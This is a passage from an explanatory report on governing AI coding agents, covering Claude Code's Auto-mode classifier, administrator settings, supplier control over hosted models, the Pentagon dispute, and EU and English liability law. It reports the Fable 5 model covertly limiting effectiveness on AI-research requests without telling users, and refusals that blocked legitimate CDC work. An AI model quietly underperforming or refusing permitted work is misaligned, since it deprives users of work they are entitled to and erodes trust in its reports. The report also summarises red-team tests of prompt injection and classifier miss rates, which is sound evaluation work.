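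People also choose their mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual for sensitive work, so manual sessions may involve live databases more often and have more potential for serious harm. The grader was a model, and the announcement doesn't report how often people agreed with its grades. The figures suggest that Auto mode didn't make serious harm more common among the sessions that Anthropic's systems noticed, but they don't show that it cut harm by more than half.

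Anthropic also says that Team and Enterprise users who adopted Auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests. Auto mode may not have caused all of those extra pull requests, because early adopters of AI tools are often already more productive, as they were at the customer-support company that He and colleagues studied.

### Tests by outside companies

Anthropic hired two outside companies to test Auto mode. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted artificial harmful actions into records of real coding work. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the share of these actions it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the improvement was on test cases Anthropic had never seen, so it didn't come only from adjusting the classifier to known examples. Apollo built the cases to find failures, so the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use.

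Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models it tested in Auto mode. The same attempts succeeded only 0.09% of the time when the models ran in bypass mode, so most of the protection in this test came from the models themselves. The result is therefore limited evidence of how much protection the classifier adds. The 720 attempts are also not independent, since they repeat the same 72 scenarios.

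### Willison's objections

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that an automatic check is better than asking people to approve commands all day. But he pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He also doubted that any version of Auto mode could protect against harmful software that looks like a routine part of project setup.

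Anthropic had already accepted part of this in its announcement. It said that Auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and recommended that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic employees were more confident about prompt injection. One wrote that the company should have titled the post "defeating the lethal trifecta", after the combination that makes agents like OpenClaw risky.

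*Shall We Approve?* (October 2026) supports Willison's doubt about software that looks routine. It describes two tasks in which Auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested, but the command also did damage they hadn't requested. Two examples can't show how common this is, but they show a limit of judging a command mainly by its text and the user's request. The paper proposes running each command in a sandbox first and giving the reviewing model a short report of what changed. With the report, approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without it.

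Willison's preferred solution was to give agents no access to data or tools that could cause serious harm. This would also limit the damage when a check misses something, but it has the same trade-off as isolating OpenClaw, since an agent with less access is less useful. Anthropic has since added a limit of this kind, in a September release that lets Claude name the internet addresses a sandboxed command needs. The classifier reviews these addresses with the command, and the sandbox blocks any others.

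### From an option to the default

Auto mode went from an optional preview to the usual starting mode between March and August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on March 24 for Team plans. Developers had to enable it and then select it, and administrators could disable it. On July 10, Anthropic made it available to everyone. From August 14, new sessions on the individual Pro and Max plans and on Team plans started in Auto mode. People who had already chosen another starting mode kept it, though Claude Code might prompt them once to switch.

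AWS's default lock on new storage buckets added a restriction, while Anthropic's new default handed most of the user's decisions to a model.

Enterprise customers and those who used Claude through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider kept the old default at first. Anthropic said this would give administrators "time to review the change". It planned to switch these customers within about a month and promised to notify Enterprise administrators beforehand. On September 23, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed Manual as the starting mode for Enterprise plans. According to Anthropic's changelog, Auto became the starting mode on September 28 for interactive terminal sessions and sessions in the code editor VS Code, on every plan and provider, unless someone had set another mode.

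Enterprise customers therefore had about seven weeks between the announcement and the change. That is long enough for a security review like GitLab's, if someone at the company saw the announcement and decided that the new default called for one. The changelog entry contains no mention of a notice to administrators.

In a later announcement, on October 22, Anthropic said that Auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before it became the default for their organizations. This seems to concern apps other than the terminal. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), current as of November 12, lists Auto as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. An administrator who read only the October announcement could reasonably have thought that developers' terminals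 still started in Manual.

Sessions still start in Manual mode at organizations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, though their developers can switch to Auto mode. Scripted runs, which have no user to answer a prompt, also start in Manual. Some of them started in Auto mode from September 29 until a later version changed them back.

### What administrators can fix

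Companies can replace the supplier's default through managed settings. These override a developer's own settings, though Anthropic's *Managed settings* mentions a few cases where a stricter personal setting still counts. According to Anthropic's *Set up Claude Code for your organization*, an administrator can deliver them through Claude's admin console, through the system that manages company laptops, or as a file on each computer. They can control the following:

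| Managed setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| Starting mode | Each terminal session begins in the chosen mode, but the developer can switch |
| Auto mode disabled | Nobody can select Auto mode |
| Bypass mode disabled | Nobody can skip the prompts and checks altogether |
| Rules that refuse actions | Claude Code refuses matching actions in every mode |
| Rules that require a prompt | A person has to approve matching actions, even in Auto mode |
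| Organization's rules only | Claude Code ignores permission rules that developers have written |
| Trusted locations | The classifier treats the company's own repositories and services as internal |

If an administrator only sets Manual as the starting mode, a developer can still change to Auto mode by pressing Shift and Tab. A company that wants people to approve every risky command has to disable Auto mode, and should disable bypass mode as well. If it disables only Auto mode, developers who are tired of prompts may choose bypass, and the company would have less checking than before. The payroll company Gusto adopted Auto mode partly because prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

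Most companies probably want something in between. A company could leave routine work to the classifier and require a person to approve anything that sends code to a shared repository. People are more likely to read prompts if they get only one or two a day, though the experiment suggests they would still miss a lot. Companies can also use managed settings to give agents more freedom. The health-benefits company Garner Health used them to make Auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

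Claude Code used to show developers an approval prompt before it applied certain settings from Anthropic's servers. On October 31, Anthropic removed that prompt for Team and Enterprise logins.

A developer who uses a personal account on a personal laptop still gets Anthropic's default. Anthropic can also turn off Auto mode from its own servers. New sessions that would have started in Auto then start in Manual, even if the developer's company chose Auto as the starting mode.

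### How Codex compares

OpenAI's Codex relies more than Claude Code does on limiting what a command can reach. According to OpenAI, in March 2026 its default sandbox for local work kept network access off unless the user enabled it. Commands inside the sandbox pose little risk to other systems, and Codex needs approval to go outside it. Claude Code's sandbox is optional, so a harmful command that the classifier misses may run with all the developer's access.

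OpenAI has its own version of the automatic check. In *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*, Vaughan (2026) explains that a separate agent can review requests to leave the sandbox, but in May these requests still went to the user by default. In the Trajectory Labs test that Anthropic commissioned, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against Codex with this reviewer on. OpenAI had updated the reviewer by the time Anthropic published that figure, and the test left out both companies' own browser safeguards.

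OpenAI turns the reviewer on for its own staff. *Running Codex safely* says the company also requires the sandbox and requires approval before Codex contacts unfamiliar internet domains. Anthropic likewise uses Auto mode by default for its employees, so at both companies a model now makes many of the decisions that a permission prompt would leave to a person.

Codex gives administrators powers similar to those in Claude Code. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates *requirements*, which users can't override, from *managed defaults*, which users can change during a session and which Codex restores at the next start. OpenAI also publishes the policy that its reviewer follows, and a company can replace part of it with its own version, which takes precedence over anything a developer writes.

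## Model suppliers that limit or withdraw access

An employer's settings govern an agent only while the supplier keeps offering the model behind it. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide. Three days later, because of an order from the US government, it disabled Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for all customers, including any company that had approved Fable 5.

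### What a supplier can do with a model it hosts

Most agents use a *hosted* model, which runs on servers that the supplier or a cloud partner controls. The harness sends a request to those servers for every step of a task, and the supplier can refuse any request. The supplier can also set terms of use, suspend accounts, turn away customers in certain countries and choose who gets a new model first. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners that maintain critical infrastructure, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their systems, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

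Refusals can get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and knew that it was refusing some of the agency's prompts. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

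A hidden change to the model is harder to deal with. The document Anthropic published with Fable 5 disclosed that Claude would recognize requests aimed at developing advanced language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't know whether the model had failed or Anthropic had held it back. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that critics called this "secret sabotage" and that Anthropic had backed down by the day after the release. The company apologized and promised to make the limits visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

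At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government order restricting access to its Fable and Mythos models. The Commerce Department had used export controls, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. The company disabled the models for everyone to be sure of complying. It presumably had no quick way to tell who was American, since logins and payment cards don't show nationality. Anthropic's other models kept working, so most agents could keep running on an older one.

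Amazon researchers had prompted the order by using Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and customers began regaining access the next day. But Anthropic had added safeguards that blocked some security questions and passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Some users complained that coding had become more restricted. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding tasks would also go to Opus 4.8, so a company that had tested Fable 5 in June would have needed to retest it after access returned.

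### Claude subscriptions and outside agents

A supplier can also discourage a use by charging more for it. In early 2026, many people ran OpenClaw on a flat-rate Claude subscription. The Next Web (2026) reported that from April 4, Pro and Max subscriptions no longer covered this, and users had to pay separately for what their agents consumed. Anthropic planned to extend the rule to all outside harnesses within weeks. In an email quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*, it offered customers a one-time credit worth a month's subscription.

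Anthropic said that it was short of capacity and was putting its own products first. A flat fee works only if most people use much less than the plan allows, and agents can work without a break. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) estimates that a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests. Suppose, for illustration, that each request costs the supplier one cent. A person who sends 100 a day then costs $30 a month, and an agent that sends 3,000 a day costs $900. The agent would cost thirty times as much at any price per request.

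This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain which tools Anthropic's subscriptions covered, since they still covered Claude Code, which is also an agent. Anthropic had a commercial reason to steer people towards its own harness, whether or not that affected the decision.

Users mostly complained about the cost, which The Next Web put at up to 50 times what some had paid before. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* reports a first-hand experience of charges of $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 over 30 days. It calls them unacceptable but acknowledges that the usage was demanding. OpenClaw's creator, who by then worked for Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, called the change a betrayal of open-source developers.

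In May, Anthropic restored support for outside agents on paid plans but capped their usage with a separate monthly credit. Many people objected to this too, and some said they were switching to Codex. OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free Codex use. People who say on social media that they are leaving don't always do so. Axios expected every supplier to move away from unlimited use eventually.

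OpenClaw users could still pay Anthropic for Claude by the request or connect OpenClaw to another supplier's model. But when an employee had been running a work agent on a personal subscription, the email went only to the employee. The employer might not have known it relied on the agent until the agent stopped.

### When the customer has the weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. If a developer publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can download the model and run it. The developer doesn't see the requests, so it can't refuse them or suspend the sender. It can put conditions in the license and train the model to refuse some tasks, but users can weaken those refusals with further training. It also can't recall a flawed version, much as Apache couldn't remove vulnerable copies of Log4j.

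Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company. Like any supplier, that company can cut them off, but they can move the same model to another host.

The main drawback of open-weight models is that they are less capable. In late 2026 the best of them, which were Chinese, were some months behind the best closed models. That may not matter to a developer who wants help with a failing test, but it would matter to one who relies on an agent for a full day's work.

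Governments may also restrict open models. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering limits on them, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). Twenty-five companies signed a letter defending open weights, and OpenAI and Google soon joined them. Anthropic was then the only major AI lab that hadn't signed, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but Masnick argued that the restrictions it favored would remove what makes open models useful. A ban could keep companies from adopting new open models but wouldn't erase the copies they already had.

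Customers can also get some of this independence with a closed model if it runs on systems they control. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national-security agencies, is the best-documented example, because a court had to establish what Anthropic could still do to it. The Claude Gov column below follows the California court's findings.

| Supplier's power | Hosted model | Claude Gov at the Pentagon | Downloaded open weights |
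|---|---|---|---|
| Set terms of use | Yes, and it can watch for violations | Yes, but it can't see how the customer uses the model | Through the license |
| Refuse requests | Through training and live checks | Through training only | Through training, which users can undo |
| Cut off a user | Immediately | Not once the model is in place | No |
| Change the model | At any time | Only by supplying a new one, which the customer tests first | Only if the user downloads a new one |

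### The Pentagon dispute

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited uses including lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept those two restrictions but gave up most of the others.

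Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but refused to let a supplier have a veto over the military. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, later said that Anthropic had expected the military to call the company in real time for any exception. If so, the Pentagon's objection is easy to understand, because a commander can't wait for a supplier's approval during an operation.

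On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and on March 3 he formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

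### How agencies and contractors stopped

Civilian agencies moved quickly to cut off Claude. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration announced it was suspending Claude on an AI platform for federal agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked access. A State Department message told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and Homeland Security leaders called for firewall blocks. The Pentagon, however, gave its own units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Administrators can switch off a model on a central platform in an afternoon, but teams that have built software around it need time to find and test a replacement.

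Contractors had to work out what the orders covered. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, advised them to check their contracts for supply-chain clauses and warned that their customers might tell them not to use Anthropic's products. Many contractors began assessing how much they relied on Claude, and one of Anthropic's partners moved a contract for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Trade associations told the court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". The associations supported Anthropic's case, so they had reason to stress the disruption, but the government didn't dispute that contractors were reconsidering Claude.

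The associations also said contractors had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude. This is a particular problem with coding agents, because a company can uninstall Claude Code in minutes but may not know which lines of its software Claude wrote if its developers turned off commit signatures.

Government lawyers later described a much narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could still use it under a general license to write software for military systems. Firms that had dropped Claude entirely had done more than this narrower ban required, though they couldn't have known that from Hegseth's announcement in February.

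### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27, the California court ruled that the first designation was unlawful. The law behind that designation defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national-security system. The court held that this meant covert acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms didn't qualify. It also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

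Much of the government's case had been about Anthropic's control over Claude. A Pentagon memo warned that the company could disable or alter the model during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not, and the government had nothing to counter it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. That is possible, since tests may not reveal behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. But any supplier could do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models, so the remaining question was whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic.

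On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because it was his job to balance the risks of new technology. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also found the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued integration into its systems a national-security risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and both judges in the majority suggested that its unpredictability and the government's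 distrust of Anthropic could justify the decision. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had criticized Hegseth's decision at that hearing, dissented.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but they reflect different views of how much a court should question the Pentagon's judgment. The California court asked for a reason to expect sabotage and found none, while the appeals court left that judgment to Hegseth. The California court seems to have the stronger argument about the technology, but the appeals court's deference doesn't depend on the Pentagon being right about it.

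The September ruling supports limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown. The government's earlier assurance about writing software concerned the other designation, so it may no longer protect contractors. The ruling doesn't support the blanket ban on doing business with Anthropic, because the government conceded in California that no law authorized it.

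On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

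### Safeguard or dependence

One argument for supplier control as a safeguard is that it reaches users whom nobody else supervises. If a developer runs an agent without telling anyone, the employer can't limit it, but the supplier of a hosted model can still refuse a dangerous request. A supplier can also correct a flaw for all its customers at once. It may also see a danger before legislators have dealt with it, as Amodei argues about surveillance.

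The Pentagon case is weaker support for this view than it seems. Anthropic's two limits on Claude Gov existed only in a contract. The company couldn't enforce them technically or see whether the military respected them, so they depended largely on the military's willingness to honor them.

People who see companies as dependent on their model suppliers can cite two cases from 2026 in which customers had little say. Anthropic changed what subscriptions covered because it was short of capacity, and a government order cut off access to Fable 5 for companies around the world that had no influence over that government. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that such restrictions give other countries a strong reason to develop their own advanced models. Neither case involved a supplier cutting off customers it had caught misusing a model. Suppliers surely do that too, but suspended accounts rarely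 make the news, so the well-known cases probably make supplier control look more arbitrary than it is.

Both views can be right, because a supplier that can stop a criminal's agent within seconds can stop a hospital's just as quickly. Customers accept safeguards more easily when they can see them, so even people who shared Anthropic's concerns found the hidden limits in Fable 5 hard to defend.

Customers can reduce their dependence on a supplier but not remove it. They can choose a harness that works with several models, test a second model in advance and keep an open-weight model in reserve. On March 2, three days after the order to stop, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives." A large customer may also be able to negotiate notice of changes. A developer on a personal subscription accepts the supplier's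 standard terms, and the employer isn't a party to them.

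## Laws and proposals on who is responsible for agents

Suppose a developer and a recruiter at the same German company each use an AI agent that the company hasn't approved, logging in with personal accounts. The developer uses it to fix bugs and the recruiter uses it to sort job applications. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law whose rules take effect in stages, places duties mainly on providers and deployers of AI systems. A *provider* develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and a *deployer* uses one. The company didn't develop the agent, so its duties depend mostly on whether it can be the deployer of software it doesn't know about.

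### "Under its authority"

The EU AI Act defines a deployer as any person, company or public body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Fixing bugs and sorting applications are both work, so the exception doesn't apply, and either the company or the employee should be the deployer.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #22* (2025) describes the law as unclear on staff who use free AI tools in a browser. An employer that merely allows or tolerates such tools may not have authority over their use. An employer probably does have authority if the tools are integral to people's work.

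The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explained the word "authority" in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026). It means "assuming responsibility over the decision to deploy the system" and over how people use it. A company can have authority without technical control. Employees who act under the company's instructions and control are not separate deployers. When someone uses AI on behalf of a professional deployer, that deployer's transparency duties apply.

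Both sides can cite the guidelines. The recruiter is sorting applications on the company's behalf, which suggests that the company is responsible. But nobody in charge decided to deploy the agent, and the recruiter chose it without instructions. The guidelines are also non-binding and cover only the Act's transparency rules.

The German text of the Act, which is as valid as every other language version, doesn't settle the question either. It refers to use "in eigener Verantwortung", roughly "on one's own responsibility". A company is responsible for how it selects staff, but a recruiter who hides a tool from it is arguably acting on their own responsibility.

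Three further arguments support treating the employer as the deployer. *KI-Compliance durch KI-Kompetenz* (Ruttloff, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) points out that, according to the Commission, companies whose staff use ChatGPT at work must teach them about its risks. That duty falls only on providers and deployers, so the Commission seems to regard these employers as deployers. Data-protection law offers a parallel. The law firm Magnusson writes that an employer remains responsible for personal data that staff paste into an AI tool, even if the employee chose the tool. The parallel is imperfect because the company decided to collect the applicants' data but never decided to use the agent. Finally, if ignorance were a defense, a company that searched for unapproved agents would take on duties that a competitor could avoid by not searching.

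The main argument on the other side is that a company can't follow the instructions for a system it doesn't know it has, or appoint someone to oversee that system. It would be harsh to hold a company to those duties if it had banned the agent, checked for it and still missed it.

An employer that knows about an agent and lets staff carry on using it is therefore probably a deployer. One that has banned the agent and enforces the ban has a good case that it isn't. Many companies are in between, because they have a policy but don't check whether staff follow it. No court seems to have ruled on the point. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left its definition of a deployer unchanged. But it requires the Commission to write guidelines on the duties of deployers of high-risk systems, which could address this question.

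### What a deployer must do, and from when

Most of a deployer's duties concern *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists them. A deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign trained people with enough authority to oversee the system;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative;
- monitor the system, suspend it if it seems to present a risk, and report serious incidents;
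- keep the system's logs for at least six months, if it controls them;
- tell workers before using the system on them, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them.

These duties make more sense for an organization than for a recruiter acting alone, who would have to appoint and supervise themselves. Some would also be hard to apply to hidden use. For example, the company may not control the logs in a personal account.

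Under the EU AI Act, the recruiter's agent would probably be high-risk, but the developer's probably wouldn't. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of common agents that puts those that screen and rank job candidates in the high-risk category. For coding agents, it lists only the transparency rules and, if the code goes into products, the Cyber Resilience Act. The classification depends largely on whose rights or safety a system affects. Being able to delete a company's live database doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk, so the Act's strictest rules mostly don't address the access that makes coding agents dangerous to employers.

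The same AI program can be high-risk or exempt, depending on how it is used. BDA's *EU AI Act* (2026), a guide from the German employers' federation, says that an HR department that uses Google's Gemini to compare and pre-sort applications takes on the duties for high-risk systems. Using AI only to find duplicate applications could be exempt as a narrow task. An employer may also become a provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Freshfields gives the use of a general chatbot in recruitment as a possible example. On the strictest reading, a recruiter could make the company a provider with one prompt. Providers must produce technical documentation and have the system assessed before use.

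None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need in order to show compliance weren't ready, as the law firm Cooley explains, and the EU postponed them. A deployer's position in early December 2026 is as follows:

| Duty | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited uses | For example, recognizing emotions at work | February 2, 2025 |
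| Avoid newly prohibited uses | Creating sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| Support staff's AI literacy | All AI systems | February 2, 2025, in a weaker form since July 27, 2026 |
| Disclose AI use | Deepfakes, some published text, emotion recognition and biometric categorization | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk duties | Recruitment, education, credit and other listed uses | December 2, 2027 |
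| High-risk duties | AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

In a presentation on the proposed delay, the Council of the EU reasoned that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Other rights that depend on the classification therefore have no practical effect before then, even if their own start date has passed.

The company in the example currently has to do little more than support AI literacy. The old rule required employers to do their best to ensure that staff understood AI well enough. The new rule requires them to take measures to help staff learn, but does not require them to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* advises employers to keep records of those measures.

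Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, warned that unauthorized AI use could lead to fines of tens of millions of euros under the AI Act or data-protection law. For an ordinary coding agent, a fine of that size is more likely under data-protection law. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But BDA wrote a week later that Germany hadn't yet passed the law it needed to impose fines, and that the literacy duty carries no fine of its own.

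BDA advises that a German employer that neglects AI training breaches its duty of care and may owe damages if harm results. An injured person may also be able to claim damages on the ground that the employer broke a law meant to protect them. BDA represents employers, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate their liability.

### When an English employee breaks the rules

English courts have dealt with disobedient employees for much longer. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer has to pay for a wrong an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

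Banning an act doesn't necessarily protect an employer from liability for it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver caused an accident by blocking a rival's bus. The company was liable even though it had instructed its drivers not to race or obstruct other buses. In *Rose v Plenty* (1976), a milkman let a 13-year-old boy help on his round, against his employer's orders, and injured him by driving carelessly. The Court of Appeal held the employer liable because the boy was helping to deliver its milk, so the milkman was still doing his job, though in a way his employer had forbidden.

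An employer is not vicariously liable for what an employee does in pursuit of a private aim. An auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that Morrisons was not liable, because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta against it.

A developer who secretly uses an agent to fix bugs for the employer is much more like the milkman than the auditor. If the developer carelessly lets the agent destroy a customer's data, an English court would probably treat the agent as a forbidden way of doing authorized work. In that case, a ban on agents would protect the employer less than it might under the AI Act.

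Vicarious liability requires a wrong by an employee, and an agent isn't a legal person, so it can't commit one. If the developer using the agent took reasonable care and it still did damage, the employer may not be vicariously liable. A customer would often do better to sue for breach of contract, since the company has to keep its promises whichever tool its staff used.

### Guidance for agents the organization knows about

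Official guidance on agents mostly presumes that an organization has decided to use them. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate legal category and that the rules for AI systems and models already cover them. It calls the Commission's views "only preliminary". It mainly covers which rules apply to an agent and does not help employers find agents already in use.

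Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a more detailed framework in January 2026, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It tells organizations to assess and limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable for it, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. This order is sensible for a planned rollout, but if a developer has already been running an agent for three months, the organization has missed the first step.

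In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a standards initiative for agents in early 2026, and its cybersecurity center published a concept paper on giving agents their own identities and permissions. However, an administrator can issue an identity only to an agent that someone has declared. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) comes closer to addressing undeclared agents, because it tells organizations to set up a way to inventory their AI systems.

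*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the joint guidance by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, is also for organizations that are choosing to adopt agents. Its warnings about excessive privileges apply equally to unapproved agents, but a security team can't reduce the privileges of an agent it hasn't found.

The NCSC, the UK partner, instead assumes in its own advice on shadow AI that employees will adopt tools before anyone has assessed them. China likewise allowed for unknown agents in its notices on OpenClaw, since it told some organizations to report existing installations.

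Legal advice also tends to start with an inventory. BDA first recommends listing every AI system in the company. Nannini and colleagues tell providers to go further and list an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A provider can do this for a product it designed, but an employer would have to redo much of the list whenever a developer added a connector.

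Martin Schirmbacher, a lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *Mitigating the risks of ‘shadow AI’*, doubts that banning unauthorized AI is practical. He recommends monitoring for unapproved tools and an approval process that encourages staff to report what they use early. The NCSC similarly advises against blaming staff. This approach creates a legal risk, because an employer that learns of an agent and leaves it running can no longer say that it didn't know.

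### Responsibility for the designer

Some researchers would put more responsibility on whoever designs the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to work without its user. Developers can choose this separately from how capable the agent is. The essay distinguishes five roles for the user, from least to most autonomy for the agent:

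1. An *operator* plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can take over.
3. A *consultant* gives feedback while the agent plans and does the work.
4. An *approver* signs off on certain actions.
5. An *observer* watches.

The essay also separates autonomy from *agency*, which depends partly on the tools an agent can use. An agent that only does sums all night has high autonomy and low agency, while one that can change many systems but keeps asking for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. Autonomy and agency correspond closely to two of the four decisions of control: which actions an agent takes without asking, and what it can reach. Claude Code's move from Manual to Auto mode illustrates the essay's main claim, since Anthropic changed the user's role without needing a different model.

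The essay proposes *autonomy certificates*, which an outside body would issue to certify how an agent behaves. An employer could then approve agents up to a certain level without testing each one.

Users can undermine this by changing the design. Many people have given Claude Code rules that let commands run without a prompt, and anyone can edit OpenClaw's code. A certificate for the agent as the developer released it would be of little use for judging these installations. For Claude Code, a certifier could instead rate the product by the most autonomous mode it offers, since the developer decides whether to include a mode that skips every check. This wouldn't work for open-source agents, whose users can add such a mode themselves.

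### Duties for several parties

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) divides responsibility among three parties. The *model developer* trains the model. The *system deployer* builds and runs the product around it, including the tools and the interface. The *user* starts the agent and gives it instructions. The paper proposes seven practices, including testing whether an agent is suitable for a task, requiring approval for some actions, setting safe defaults, monitoring the agent automatically and making sure someone can always stop it.

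The paper and the AI Act use "deployer" differently. In the paper's terms, Anthropic is both the model developer and the system deployer of Claude Code, and the person typing is the user. Under the AI Act, Anthropic is the provider, and the user's employer may be the deployer.

Parties that share responsibility may blame each other, as Vercel and Context.ai did. Shavit and colleagues anticipate this and want at least one human or organization to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. They see agreed practices as a way to work out who fell short.

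That leaves an employer who doesn't know about the agent without a clear place in their scheme. The employee who installed the agent is the user, but may be unable to change the company's database permissions or pay for the damage. Vicarious liability can fill part of this gap by making the employer pay for its employee's carelessness. Unlike a list of good practices for users, it also gives the employer a reason to find out what staff are running.

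### Identifiers for agents

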